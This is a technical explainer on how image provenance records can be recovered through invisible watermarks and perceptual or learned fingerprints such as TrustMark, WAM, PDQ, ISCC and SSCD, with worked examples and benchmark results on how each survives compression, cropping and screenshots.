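Sander, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta developed the Watermark Anything Model (WAM), described in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024). Its extractor outputs 33 numbers per pixel, one to estimate whether the pixel carries a watermark and 32 to estimate the message bits. The software discards the pixels that seem unmarked, averages the estimates of each bit across the remaining pixels, and rounds each average to 0 or 1. To prepare the networks for this, the researchers combined parts of marked and unmarked images during training.

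WAM can also read several messages from one image by grouping pixels whose bits are similar. If the flood scene and the bus each had its own WAM watermark, a browser could recover two keys and fetch both manifests. In one test, Sander and colleagues hid five messages in separate regions, each covering a tenth of the image. After they flipped the image and changed its contrast, WAM read more than 95% of the bits correctly. At that accuracy, a 32-bit message can still have one or two wrong bits, and WAM has no error correction either. A later system, MaskMark, locates marked areas more accurately than WAM in nearly all the tests in *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025).

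WAM's 32-bit payload is a bigger obstacle to recovery. It allows only about 4.3 billion keys, so a million images with random keys would produce about 116 pairs with the same key. An operator could avoid this by numbering its images in sequence, but a shared worldwide system would soon run out of numbers.

### Marks added during generation

TrustMark, PixelSeal and WAM all mark finished pictures, so they work on photographs as well as AI images. But marking is a separate step, and people who run an open-source generator on their own computers can skip it. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Stable Signature* that a user could turn off the watermark in the open-source version of Stable Diffusion by disabling one line of code.

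Stable Signature, a method by Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, builds the watermark into the image generator itself. Generators like Stable Diffusion first create a compressed version of the picture, which a separate network then turns into pixels. The researchers retrain this network so that every picture it produces contains a particular string of bits, which leaves no separate marking step to remove.

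However, every picture from the same copy of the generator carries the same bits. A company can give different groups of users different copies and later tell which copy made a picture, but it can't use the bits to identify an individual picture. *METR* (2024) argues that the method is impractical for a service with millions of users because each message needs a newly trained network. Giving every image its own key would be even harder. METR's method hides the message in the random noise from which generation starts, so it can change the message without retraining the generator.

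### Presence marks and identifier marks

Researchers call a watermark multi-bit if it carries a message and zero-bit if it can only be detected. A multi-bit watermark can be used to retrieve a specific manifest only if its message differs from image to image. If a company put the same 256-bit PixelSeal message into every image, a match would show only that the image probably came from that company.

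An identifier doesn't by itself show that an image is watermarked, because an extractor outputs bits for any image, including unmarked ones. TrustMark's software checks whether the bits form a valid BCH string, although unmarked images sometimes pass by chance. WAM's per-pixel scores indicate whether a watermark is present. PixelSeal has no such indicator, so the software has to compare the bits with known keys.

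A developer could also reserve part of the payload for a fixed pattern that every marked image shares. A random string would match a twenty-bit pattern about once in a million tries, though Sander and colleagues cite evidence that the bits extracted from unmarked images are not truly random. In TrustMark's BCH_5 mode, the pattern would leave only 41 bits for the identifier, and a billion random keys would then produce about 227,000 colliding pairs, compared with 0.2 without the pattern.

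## How does a hash lookup find an image that has changed?

If the flood picture has lost its watermark, or never had one, software has to compute a key from the picture itself. It hashes the copy on the reader's screen and compares that hash with those a repository stored at publication. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, calls this hash matching in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). The hash function determines which changes a copy can go through and still match.

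### Exact hashes

The simplest lookup uses a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256. The repository indexes each manifest by its hash, and a lookup returns either the manifest or nothing. This takes about as long with a billion entries as with a thousand. A wrong match practically never happens, because two different files would have to produce the same 256 bits.

An exact hash is enough if the file hasn't changed, for example when the user emails the flood picture to a newspaper. A hash that skips the metadata still matches after a program has deleted the manifest. A hash of the decoded pixel values, rather than of the file, also matches after a lossless conversion, such as from PNG to TIFF. Kazempourradi and colleagues counted 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints on C2PA's algorithm list in September 2026, and one of those fingerprints is actually a cryptographic hash.

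Lossy re-encoding changes any exact hash of an image, just as it breaks the hard binding. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) describes the same problem for police looking for known illegal images, because the services people use to share them often convert them to other formats.

### A perceptual hash by hand

The average hash is a simple perceptual hash that compares grey squares with their average. A person can work it out by hand on a small enough grid. The first grid below shows the flood picture in four rows of four squares, with bright sky at the top, dark buildings at the sides and water in the middle. The second shows the same picture after re-encoding.

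```
original                re-encoded
200 210 205 190         198 211 203 192
 90 180 170  60          92 178 171  61
 80 130 125  70          78 131 127  69
110 140 135 100         112 141 139 101
```

The original's average is 137.2. Writing 1 for each square brighter than that and 0 for the others, row by row, gives the first code below. The re-encoded copy's average is 137.8, and the same procedure gives the second code.

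```
original      1111 0110 0000 0100
re-encoded    1111 0110 0000 0110
```

All sixteen values changed, but only the square that went from 135 to 139 crossed the average. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of places in which they differ, here 1. Brightening the whole picture by 20 levels would not change the code, because the average would also rise by 20. A photograph of a football match, with a dark stand above a bright pitch, might give 0000 1111 1111 0110, at a distance of 11.

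Cropping changes the code more. If someone cuts off the top quarter of the flood picture and software stretches the rest over the same grid, each square covers a different part of the scene. The code becomes 0110 0110 0110 0110, which differs from the original's in five places. Two random sixteen-bit codes differ in five or fewer places about one time in ten, so a distance of five is weak evidence that the pictures are related.

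With such a short code, even a distance of 1 is weak evidence of a match. Among a million random codes, about 260 would be that close to the flood picture's code. Practical hashes use more bits, and more carefully chosen ones.

### PDQ

PDQ is a 256-bit hash that Facebook (now Meta) developed to recognise harmful images it has already identified. The company released the code with *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), which points out that organisations can compare hashes without the original image.

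The software first shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and converts it to brightness values. According to *gopdq* (2026), a version of PDQ in the Go programming language, the weights are 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue. Green has the largest weight because people are most sensitive to it. The software then averages neighbouring values to get a 64 by 64 grid.

The next step is a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns. The broadest patterns fade once from light to dark across the picture, and the finest alternate with almost every square. Apart from a constant factor, the strength of each pattern is

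$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{63}\sum_{y=0}^{63} p(x,y)\,\cos\frac{\pi(2x+1)u}{128}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2y+1)v}{128}$$

Here *p(x, y)* is the brightness of a square, and *u* and *v* set how often the pattern swings between light and dark across and down the picture. PDQ keeps a 16 by 16 grid of these values, all for broad patterns. It writes a 1 for each value above the grid's median and a 0 for each of the others, which gives 256 bits.

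A hash based on broad patterns changes little under JPEG compression, which mostly discards fine ones. Raising the contrast also has little effect, because it multiplies all the values and their median by the same factor. Dalins and colleagues converted 225,887 images from police investigations to randomly chosen formats, and the hash stayed the same for 94.85% of them. Another 5.01% differed in two bits. Hashes rarely differ in an odd number of bits because the median splits the values in half. Nearly every hash therefore has 128 ones, and two such hashes can differ only in an even number of bits.

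PDQ also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100, based on how much detail the picture contains. In a photograph of an overcast sky, most values are close to zero, so tiny disturbances can flip many bits. The *gopdq* documentation recommends discarding hashes that score below 50.

The hash changes completely if someone mirrors the image or turns it on its side. The software can therefore compute eight hashes for the query image, one for each combination of quarter turns and mirroring, and search for all of them. Dalins and colleagues warn that the extra hashes slow searches and make false matches more likely.

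### The ISCC Image-Code

The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), published as ISO 24138, includes a similar hash for images. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, it is the only open standard among the fingerprints on C2PA's list that also covers other media. Pan's *ISCC-UNIT Content-Code Image*, a draft written for the ISO standard, sets out the steps for computing the image hash.

The software turns the picture upright if its metadata contains an orientation tag, and puts a white background behind any transparent parts. It crops borders of uniform colour, converts the picture to grey and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. Then it applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT), takes the eight-by-eight corner that holds the broadest patterns and compares each value with that corner's median. Each comparison gives one bit, so the default code is 64 bits long. For a longer code, the software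 does the same with up to three more squares of values, which gives a maximum of 256 bits.

Border trimming helps when someone adds a plain frame around the picture. PDQ shrinks the frame along with the picture, so everything inside moves to a different place on the grid, whereas ISCC cuts the frame off first. When Kazempourradi and colleagues padded images by 25%, only ISCC among the perceptual hashes they tested still found the originals.

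But the trimming can also make the code unstable. Many of the researchers' test images were product photographs on white backgrounds. Adding a TrustMark watermark stopped 62% of the images from matching their unmarked originals by ISCC code, compared with 0.3% by PDQ. According to the researchers, the faint watermark makes a white border slightly uneven, so the software trims it differently. This is another reason to compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

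The software that computes the fingerprint may also differ between publication and lookup. The ISCC draft defines the code only for a given 32 by 32 grid of values, and advises developers who want identical codes to use the same tool for the steps that produce the grid. The *gopdq* developers warn that different resizing libraries can produce slightly different PDQ hashes. Using the same software on two kinds of processor, Kazempourradi and colleagues got identical PDQ and ISCC codes. With an older method, the Marr–Hildreth hash, the codes differed for 89% of the images, and in 23 of 200 cases the two codes for the same file were too different to match.

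### Learned descriptors

PDQ and ISCC follow fixed rules and have none for recognising a cropped or tilted picture. A neural network can learn from examples to handle such changes. Its output, called a descriptor or embedding, is a list of a few hundred numbers, which software can treat as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

Software usually compares two descriptors by their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the arrows. If both arrows have length 1, the similarity is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Identical descriptors score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

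SSCD, a descriptor from Meta, is a good example of how developers train such a network. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, took batches of images and made two altered copies of each. The alterations included cropping, blurring, rotation, JPEG compression and pasted text or emoji, and some copies mixed two images together. The network produced a descriptor *z* for every copy, and training lowered this loss for each pair *i*, *j* from the same image:

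$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

The sum in the denominator covers all the other copies in the batch, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.2 and the batch contains two copies of other images, with similarities of 0.1 and 0.3 to copy *i*. If the true partner has a similarity of 0.9, the loss is about 0.07. If its similarity is 0.3, the loss is 0.86. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the similarity between copies of the same image and lowers it between copies of different images, which is why researchers call it contrastive. Nobody has to label the images, because the software keeps track of which copies it made from which picture.

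This loss mainly rewards the network for ranking the true partner first. A lookup also has to decide whether the best candidate is a copy at all, and for that a similarity of, say, 0.7 should mean the same for a street scene as for a portrait. Pizzi and colleagues added a second term, which penalises descriptors that lie very close to that of a different image:

$$L_{spread}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\min_{j}\,\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert$$

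Here *j* runs over copies of other images only. The term spreads the descriptors more evenly, so a single threshold works better for all kinds of pictures. In a preliminary experiment, giving the term more weight made the network better at finding copies but worse at classifying images. A copy detector has to keep the descriptors of different flooded streets apart, even though a classifier benefits from having them close together.

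### Copy detectors and general embeddings

Pizzi and colleagues count two images as copies only if they come from the same original picture. Two photographers standing side by side in the flooded street would take similar photos, but neither photo would be a copy of the other, and each should have its own manifest.

Developers train general embeddings such as Meta's DINOv2 for many tasks, and the descriptors mostly reflect what an image shows. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that this helps match heavily cropped or rotated pictures but risks matching different photographs of the same object. In their tests, such false matches rarely happened at a strict threshold.

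Another copy detector came out of the Image Similarity Challenge, a 2021 contest in which Facebook asked entrants to match 50,000 query images against a million references. Most of the queries had no match. *Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction* (Yokoo, 2021) describes the entry that won the contest's descriptor track. Another team scored higher but did not share its full solution. Yokoo trained the network on copies so distorted that people could barely recognise them, and kept 20,000 earlier descriptors in memory so that the network could contrast each new image with many others.

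Yokoo also corrected the finished descriptors. For each image, the software finds the ten most similar images in a collection that contains no copies of it, subtracts a small part of each of their descriptors and rescales the result to length 1:

$$x \leftarrow x-\frac{0.35}{10}\sum_{n=1}^{10}x_n$$

For the flood picture, those ten images would probably be other wet streets. Subtracting them removes some of what the picture shares with other wet streets, so what distinguishes it stands out more. *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (2022) reports that corrections of this general kind were among the main techniques in the top entries, along with carefully tuned alterations during training.

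In the tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, both copy detectors found more altered images than DINOv2 did, but licensing may keep companies from using the detectors. They were trained on the contest's images, which are licensed for non-commercial use only, whereas DINOv2 has a permissive licence.

### Adobe's two-stage matcher

SSCD and Yokoo's network learn to match a picture even after someone has pasted an emoji or another image onto it. That is useful for a platform looking for banned images. For provenance, it risks showing the original's record beside a doctored copy, which is why Collomosse and Parsons trained Adobe's network to react to editorial changes. Their loss has this structure:

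$$L = L_{renditions}-L_{edits}$$

Both terms of the loss have roughly the same form as SSCD's contrastive loss. The first falls when the network gives similar descriptors to an image and a resized or degraded copy of it. The second compares the image with an editorially altered copy and is subtracted, so training pushes those descriptors apart.

The network learns this distinction only from the alterations that its developers sort into each category. Some alterations are hard to classify. A platform might crop the dry side street out of the flood picture to make an automatic thumbnail, or someone might make the same crop to mislead, and the resulting pixels would be identical.

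The network's raw output for each image is a block of 7 × 7 × 256 numbers, 12,544 in all. The software compresses these into a short key and stores it in an index split across several machines. When a query arrives, the index returns a shortlist of candidates with the closest keys. A second network, the Image Comparator Network, then scores the query and each candidate as a pair, and the software discards candidates that score too low.

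Adobe needs the first stage because the comparator runs separately for every pair, which would be far too slow for a whole registry. The comparator can make up for the crudeness of the short keys because it learns which differences between two keys matter, whereas an ordinary distance combines them all by one fixed formula. Collomosse and Parsons found the comparator essential for excluding false matches at scale, though a different second stage that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested did not improve detection.

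With Adobe's approach, if someone has edited the flood picture and the matcher works as intended, the reader gets no record, even though the original's manifest might have helped her spot the edit. A more tolerant fingerprint would find the manifest but wouldn't reveal that anything had changed. Software could show her the edit by comparing the copy with the original. Kazempourradi and colleagues aligned edited images with their originals and tried six ways of marking the altered area. At a strict setting, a blurred difference between the pixels worked best. This comparison requires a repository that stores the images as well as the manifests.

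### What the match threshold does

A nearest-neighbour search always returns the closest stored fingerprint, even for an image that nobody registered. The software therefore accepts the result only if the difference falls within a threshold. For example, it might return the manifest if the closest PDQ hash differs in four bits, but report no match if it differs in 80. A looser threshold finds more heavily altered copies but also returns more wrong records.

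Meta's documentation for PDQ leaves the choice of maximum distance to the system's designer and suggests that limits of 30 or 20 have given good results. These limits look very cautious, because two unrelated hashes differ in 128 bits on average. If their bits were as random as coin tosses, the closest of a billion unrelated hashes to a given hash would typically differ from it in about 80 bits.

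The hashes of real images are not completely random. Dalins and colleagues checked how often each of PDQ's 256 bits was 1 and found that some bits had one value more often than the other, especially in a collection of similar pictures. Passport photographs, for example, all show a head and shoulders against a plain background, so the bits of their hashes match more often than they would by chance.

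Developers therefore have to set thresholds by testing. Kazempourradi and colleagues took images that were not in their registry of 98,985, altered them in the same ways as the real queries and searched for each one. They chose thresholds that counted only a tiny share of these comparisons as matches, then checked them on a separate set of unregistered images. The 64-bit ISCC code could not meet their strictest target even with a threshold of zero, because different images produced identical codes too often.

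### Storage and search costs

Computing a fingerprint takes almost no time. Kazempourradi and colleagues timed several methods on a rented server, running PDQ and ISCC on one processor thread and the neural networks on a graphics processor (GPU). The last column shows each fingerprint's size multiplied by a billion.

| Method | Time per image | Size per image | Size for a billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
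| ISCC, 64 bits | 11 ms | 8 bytes | 8 GB |
| PDQ | 31 ms | 32 bytes | 32 GB |
| Contest winner | 8.3 ms (GPU) | 1,024 bytes | 1 TB |
| DINOv2, small version | 2.0 ms (GPU) | 1,536 bytes | 1.5 TB |
| SSCD | 2.7 ms (GPU) | 2,048 bytes | 2 TB |

At the server's rental price, processing a million images costs about $1.29 with PDQ, $0.66 with DINOv2 and $2.81 with the contest winner. For a generator that makes ten million images a day, PDQ would cost about $13 a day.

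Software can also shrink a learned descriptor. Kazempourradi and colleagues multiplied DINOv2's 384 numbers by a random matrix and kept only the signs of the results, which reduced each descriptor to 32 bytes, the same size as a PDQ hash. The shortened descriptors found somewhat fewer altered copies than the full ones.

Searching is harder to scale. The software can find the closest PDQ hash by comparing the query with every stored hash. With *yume-pdq*, an optimised PDQ program, hashing an image and searching ten million hashes takes about 20 milliseconds of processor time. At that rate, searching a billion hashes would take about two seconds per query, which is practical for an occasional check, but checking every picture on a busy website would use a lot of processor time.

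Comparing learned descriptors takes more work because they are longer. Pizzi and colleagues consider approximate search the only feasible approach for large platforms. In one common method, the software sorts the stored descriptors into clusters in advance and searches only those nearest to the query. If a billion descriptors are in 30,000 clusters of equal size and the software searches ten of them, it makes about 360,000 comparisons, including those with the cluster centres. The software sometimes misses the right descriptor because that descriptor lies just inside a cluster it skipped.

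A watermark avoids this search because its identifier leads straight to one entry in an index. Hash lookup requires the search, but it works without embedding anything in the picture. A news agency could therefore register its entire archive, including pictures that have been circulating for years.

A lookup takes more work when there are many repositories, because a directory of exact keys can't show which one holds a close match for a fingerprint. Unless one service indexes all the fingerprints, the browser has to send its query to each repository in turn, and each has to search its whole collection.

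Repositories also have to agree on the method, since an SSCD descriptor can't be meaningfully compared with an index of DINOv2 descriptors. An operator that switches to a better network has to recompute every fingerprint from the original images. If it stored only manifests, it can't do this and has to keep the old network running as long as it wants those records to be searchable.

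## How well do the fallbacks survive ordinary re-encoding, and does combining them help?

Developers usually test a watermark or fingerprint on images and alterations they choose themselves, so their published success rates are hard to compare. In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues published a benchmark that runs the same tests on 25 configurations of image watermarks and 21 image fingerprints. It also combines the two kinds of key on the same altered copies, which shows how much a second key adds when the first fails.

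### How the benchmark works

The watermark tests used 85 images: 77 from three standard test collections and eight panoramas. The researchers embedded a known message in each image, altered the result in 14 ways, one at a time, and compared the decoder's output with the original message. The alterations were JPEG compression at four quality levels, WebP compression at two, two reductions in size, three centre crops, a blur, a darkening and a brightening. The researchers treat JPEG at quality 75 as the minimum test because it is a common default in software for sharing images.

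The fingerprint test is larger and harsher. The registry contains fingerprints of 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings. The researchers altered 2,000 of these photographs in 35 ways, including rotations, added borders, captions, emoji and screenshots. They then searched the registry for all 72,000 images, including the unaltered originals.

A search counts as a success only if the right original comes first and its similarity passes the threshold. The researchers calibrated each threshold on unregistered images so that about one in ten million of their comparisons with stored fingerprints would pass. One search makes 98,985 comparisons, so a search for an unregistered image should produce about 0.01 false matches on average.

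The benchmark's 85 images are enough to separate good watermarks from bad ones, but not to measure small differences. The product photographs often have plain white backgrounds, unlike a picture of a flooded street. The researchers also removed near-copies of registered images before scoring. They tested only methods with publicly available code, which leaves out SynthID and Adobe's matcher. All three authors work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software, but the company developed none of the tested methods, and the authors have published their code and results.

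The averages also give every alteration equal weight, so a 15-degree rotation counts as much as a drop in JPEG quality, even though compression is far more common than rotation on real platforms. They are useful for comparing methods, but they don't predict the share of social media images whose records a reader could recover.

### Watermarks after compression and cropping

The table shows results for seven watermark configurations. The numbers in brackets are strength settings, which are not comparable between methods. An exact payload means the decoder returned the whole message without errors, after error correction in TrustMark's case.

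| Watermark | PSNR | Bits correct after JPEG 75 | Exact payload after JPEG 75 | Exact payload, average of 14 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark-Q (1) | 42.1 dB | 99.9% | 100% | 85.2% |
| TrustMark-P (1) | 49.4 dB | 99.0% | 97.6% | 79.4% |
| WAM (1) | 45.3 dB | 99.4% | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| PixelSeal (0.2, default) | 45.9 dB | 99.8% | 76.5% | 59.0% |
| Video Seal (0.2) | 44.8 dB | 99.7% | 65.9% | 50.6% |
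| PixelSeal (0.15) | 48.3 dB | 98.8% | 31.8% | 25.4% |
| ChunkySeal (0.2) | 44.4 dB | 93.4% | 3.5% | 13.4% |

TrustMark-Q returned the exact payload for every image after JPEG compression at quality 75, while PixelSeal at strength 0.15 did so for only 31.8%. TrustMark-Q's stronger mark helps but can't be the main reason for the gap. TrustMark-P and PixelSeal at 0.15 misread about the same share of bits and are about equally hard to see. They tie on FLIP, which measures how noticeable the difference is when a viewer flips between the marked and unmarked images. Yet TrustMark-P returned the exact payload three times as often, because it has fewer bits to read and can repair up to five errors.

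Compression, resizing, blur and changes in brightness did little harm to the better watermarks, but cropping did much more. TrustMark-Q averaged 85.2% across the fourteen changes, close to the 85.7% it would score if it read every image after twelve of them and none after the other two, which are almost certainly the tighter crops. After a crop that keeps 70% of each side, TrustMark read only about 60% of the bits correctly, and after one that keeps 50%, it did no better than guessing.

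Cropping defeats TrustMark because its extractor reads a small square copy of the whole image. If someone keeps only the middle of the flood picture, the software stretches that part over the full square. Much of the watermark is still in the pixels, but the pattern is now too large and in the wrong place. A stronger watermark doesn't fix this, and raising TrustMark-Q's strength by half increased its average only from 85.2% to 85.5%. Doubling the default strength of PixelSeal, whose problem is scattered bit errors, increased its average from 59.0% to 77.1%.

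Bui and colleagues included random crops in TrustMark's training. In their own tests, which applied random combinations of the training alterations, the Q variant read 95 to 96% of the bits correctly. But accuracy varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of nine or ten percentage points. A decoder that reads most copies perfectly and a few hardly at all can produce an average like this, so the average is a poor guide to how often a lookup would succeed.

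A crop that keeps half of each side leaves a quarter of the picture. WAM, which estimates the message separately at every pixel, still read 96.4% of its bits correctly after this crop, an average of about one wrong bit in its 32-bit message. PixelSeal read 82.6% correctly, which is enough to confirm an expected key, but about 45 wrong bits out of 256 make it useless for an exact lookup. At double strength, WAM returned the exact message more often than any other configuration, averaged over the 14 changes, but its PSNR fell to 39.4 dB, and 32 bits are still too few for a large shared system.

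Most of the neural watermarks did worst on the smallest photographs (768 by 512 pixels), because each bit has fewer pixels to occupy. With PixelSeal at strength 0.125, bit accuracy after JPEG compression was 96.5% overall but 93.6% on these images. A generator that produces small images may therefore need a stronger watermark.

### Fingerprints at a strict threshold

In the next table, the middle column shows how often the fingerprint search ranked the right original first. The last column shows how often that original ranked first and also passed the threshold.

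| Fingerprint | Right original first | First and above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | 91.9% | 75.5% |
| SSCD | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| DINOv2-B (larger version) | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| DINOv2-S (small version) | 87.7% | 61.2% |
| PDQ, eight orientations | 62.3% | 54.6% |
| PDQ | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| ISCC, 64 bits | 55.8% | 42.7% |
| Average hash | 50.3% | 0% |

The threshold removes more correct matches for the neural networks than for PDQ. DINOv2-S ranked the right original first for nearly nine in ten copies, but for about a quarter of all copies the similarity was too low to accept. The loss was greatest for the average hash, which ranked the right original first for half the copies but had no usable threshold at this false-match rate.

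The ranking is fairly reliable, but some of the individual figures are not. When Kazempourradi and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of images, the contest winner's result stayed between 75% and 77%, while ISCC's ranged from 31% to 43%. A 64-bit code allows only a few thresholds, so a small change in the sample can force a much stricter one.

All the fingerprints in the table worked well after compression and resizing. They differ mostly in how well they handle changes in geometry. After a crop that keeps 70% of each side, SSCD ranked the right original first for 98% of the copies, DINOv2-S for 91%, ISCC for 12% and PDQ for none. PDQ also scored 0% after a 15-degree rotation. Searching for all eight orientations recovers images that were mirrored or rotated by quarter turns, but not images that were slightly tilted.

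The size of the gap depends on the test images. The researchers repeated the search on part of the image set from the 2021 copy-detection contest and scored the results by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. SSCD scored 0.795 and DINOv2-S 0.444 on the contest images, compared with 0.763 and 0.703 on the product photographs. The contest's organisers altered their queries with the same software that the copy detectors' developers used for training, so the contest images probably overstate the detectors' advantage. PDQ fell from 0.520 on the product photographs to 0.295 on the contest images, so its 49.5% may not hold for other images.

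To test local edits, another ordinary way for a copy to change, the researchers replaced, removed or recoloured parts of 500 registered images. This made 6,000 edited copies, many of which they then compressed, shrank or cropped. SSCD ranked the original first for 97.9% of the copies, DINOv2-S for 93.4%, PDQ for 74.6% and ISCC for 50.2%. But acceptance depended heavily on the size of the edit. At a threshold that wrongly accepted a match in about 1% of searches for unregistered images, SSCD accepted 99% of copies whose edit covered a hundredth of the image, but only 33% of those whose edit covered a quarter.

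So if someone pasted a large boat into the flooded street, a fingerprint search might find the right original and then reject it. If someone changed only a house number, the search would probably return the original's manifest with no sign of the edit.

### Which changes defeat which key

The table below compares TrustMark-Q with three fingerprints. The percentages show how often the right original came first in the search, before the software applied the threshold.

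| Change | TrustMark-Q | PDQ | ISCC | DINOv2-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, smaller size, brightness | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Added noise | Works | 100% | 52% | Less reliable than TrustMark |
| Crop to 70% of each side | Fails | 0% | 12% | 91% |
| 15-degree rotation | Fails | 0% | Almost always fails | Fails at the threshold |
| Plain border, 25% | Fails | Fails | 100% | Works |
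| Half-size copy on another photograph | Fails | 0% | 0% | 21% at most |
| Copy inside a screenshot template | Fails | 0% | 0% | 4% at most |

A five-degree tilt, a slight skew or a meme layout shifts the picture enough to defeat TrustMark, but DINOv2-S can still identify it. TrustMark does better than DINOv2-S after someone adds text or emoji, changes the perspective, or rephotographs the picture (which the researchers simulated with blur, noise and compression).

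Screenshots are the most worrying entry because people take them so often. In this test, the software placed the picture inside a template that imitates an app's screen, so the picture filled only part of the new image. The best fingerprint, the contest winner, found just 18% of the originals. A screenshot cropped to the edges of the picture should be much easier to match, since the picture is little changed beyond resizing and recompression. A reader's software could improve its chances by finding the picture within the screenshot and cropping to it before the lookup.

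### Why a second key adds so little

To test the keys together, the researchers watermarked the registered images with TrustMark-Q and altered the marked copies in the same 35 ways. The watermark returned the exact key for 62% of the copies, and DINOv2-S identified 61%. At least one of the two methods worked for 69%.

If the two keys failed independently, the combination would do much better. The watermark fails for 38% of the copies and the fingerprint for 39%, so both would fail for

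$$0.38 \times 0.39 \approx 0.15$$

If the watermark and the hash lookup failed independently, at least one would succeed for about 85% of the copies, but both failed for 31%, twice as many as independence would predict.

Combining the watermark and the fingerprint helps less than their separate success rates suggest, because the same alterations make both fail. If both worked on the same six of every ten copies, for example, using them together would still identify only 60%. The real overlap is not that complete, but neither TrustMark (the watermark) nor DINOv2-S (the fingerprint) coped with large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, screenshots, or pictures pasted onto other photographs. The fingerprint identified 61% of copies overall, but only about 18% of those on which the watermark failed.

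Both methods start by shrinking the entire image to a small square. TrustMark's extractor then looks for a pattern that covers the square, and DINOv2-S summarises the square in a single descriptor. If the flood picture fills only a corner of a screenshot, the shrunken copy contains mostly other things, and both methods work less well. DINOv2-S handles moderate crops better, but after a severe crop, the cropped image's similarity to the original can fall below the threshold even when the original still ranks first.

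The benefit of adding a fingerprint depends on which one is used. The contest winner raised the success rate from 62% to 78% and SSCD raised it to 72%, though licensing may prevent companies from using either. PDQ raised it only to 64%. ISCC identified slightly fewer copies than PDQ on its own but raised the combined rate to 66%, probably because it matches pictures with added borders, which TrustMark can't read. A second key is most useful when it works on copies that the first one misses, even if it identifies fewer copies on its own.

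By the same reasoning, a watermark that survives deep crops might add more to a fingerprint than TrustMark does. WAM is an obvious candidate, but TrustMark is the only watermark the researchers combined with the image fingerprints.

Reaching 69% also depends on how software uses the keys. In one of their tables, Young and colleagues assume that a validator checks for a manifest first, then a watermark, then a fingerprint match. In this order, software can recover the extra seven copies in a hundred only if it runs a fingerprint search whenever the decoder finds no watermark. A browser would then again have to run a search for nearly every picture on the web. A wrong key can also stop the sequence early, so Kazempourradi and colleagues warn that their combined figure does not measure the accuracy of a working system.

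In the other design described earlier, the watermark finds the record and the fingerprint confirms it. Both have to work, and at the benchmark's threshold they did so for only 55% of the copies. A real system could do better by using a looser threshold for this single comparison, but it can't exceed the 62% of copies on which the watermark works. The fingerprint check makes wrong records less likely, but it also rejects some correct ones.

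### Why the fingerprint has to come after the watermark

Watermarking slightly alters an image, which can disrupt ISCC's border trimming, as described earlier. It changed the learned descriptors less than ISCC's codes, but SSCD still failed to match 18% of the watermarked images to their unmarked originals, and DINOv2-S failed to match 6%.

These mismatches add to the effects of later damage. The software identified 47% of the altered copies when the registry held ISCC codes of the marked images, but only 19% of the same copies when it held codes of the unmarked originals, which nobody had published.

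The loss would probably be smaller for the flood picture, which has no white border to trim. A company that watermarks first avoids it. If another company later adds its own watermark, the new manifest should contain a new fingerprint, because the old one describes the image without the second watermark.

### Images that real platforms have processed

The benchmark simulates a social network's image processing by shrinking an image, compressing it at JPEG quality 70 and cropping it to 90% of its width and height. Real platforms may process images differently, and tests on them are fewer and smaller.

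For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI generators to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on 21 September 2026, as far as each platform allowed. They downloaded what they could and checked it with a metadata viewer, a C2PA validator, and OpenAI's and Google's verification tools. The platforms seemed to have stripped most of the original provenance signals, except those that OpenAI's and Google's tools can detect, which include SynthID.

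This suggests that an invisible watermark can outlast metadata on real platforms, but the evidence for images is thin. Rijsbosch and colleagues could download still images only from TikTok and X, and only three of their still images carried SynthID, one each from Gemini, ChatGPT and Runway. A surviving SynthID signal also doesn't show that a decoder could have read an identifier without error.

TikTok consistently attached its own C2PA data and metadata to downloaded files that it had labelled as AI-generated. Software that looks for a watermark only when a file has no C2PA manifest might therefore stop at TikTok's data and never search for the generator's record.

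*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID. In the paper's tests, one version, SynthID-O, withstood common alterations better than other published watermarks that work on finished images. As with TrustMark, the developers ran these tests themselves.

*SpecGuard* (2025) describes another watermark and reports tests on images shared through Facebook, Instagram and X. The decoder read close to 99% of the bits correctly on all three platforms. Photoshop's depth-blur filter did more damage, reducing bit accuracy to 85%.

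At 99% accuracy, a string as long as TrustMark's would have about one wrong bit, which TrustMark's error correction could easily repair. Without error correction, even a 61-bit key would contain at least one error about 46% of the time if each bit failed independently. The platform results are encouraging for watermarks in general, but recovering the flood picture's manifest still depends on how well error correction protects the payload.

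## How often does a lookup return the wrong record by accident?

A lookup that returns the wrong record can make the reader believe something false about a picture, while one that finds nothing only leaves her knowing as little as before. Suppose a resident photographs a real flood and the lookup returns the manifest of an AI-generated picture. The reader sees a statement that a generative model made the image, with a valid signature from a well-known company. The opposite mistake could put a press photographer's name on an AI-generated picture of a flood, which misleads the reader and hurts the photographer.

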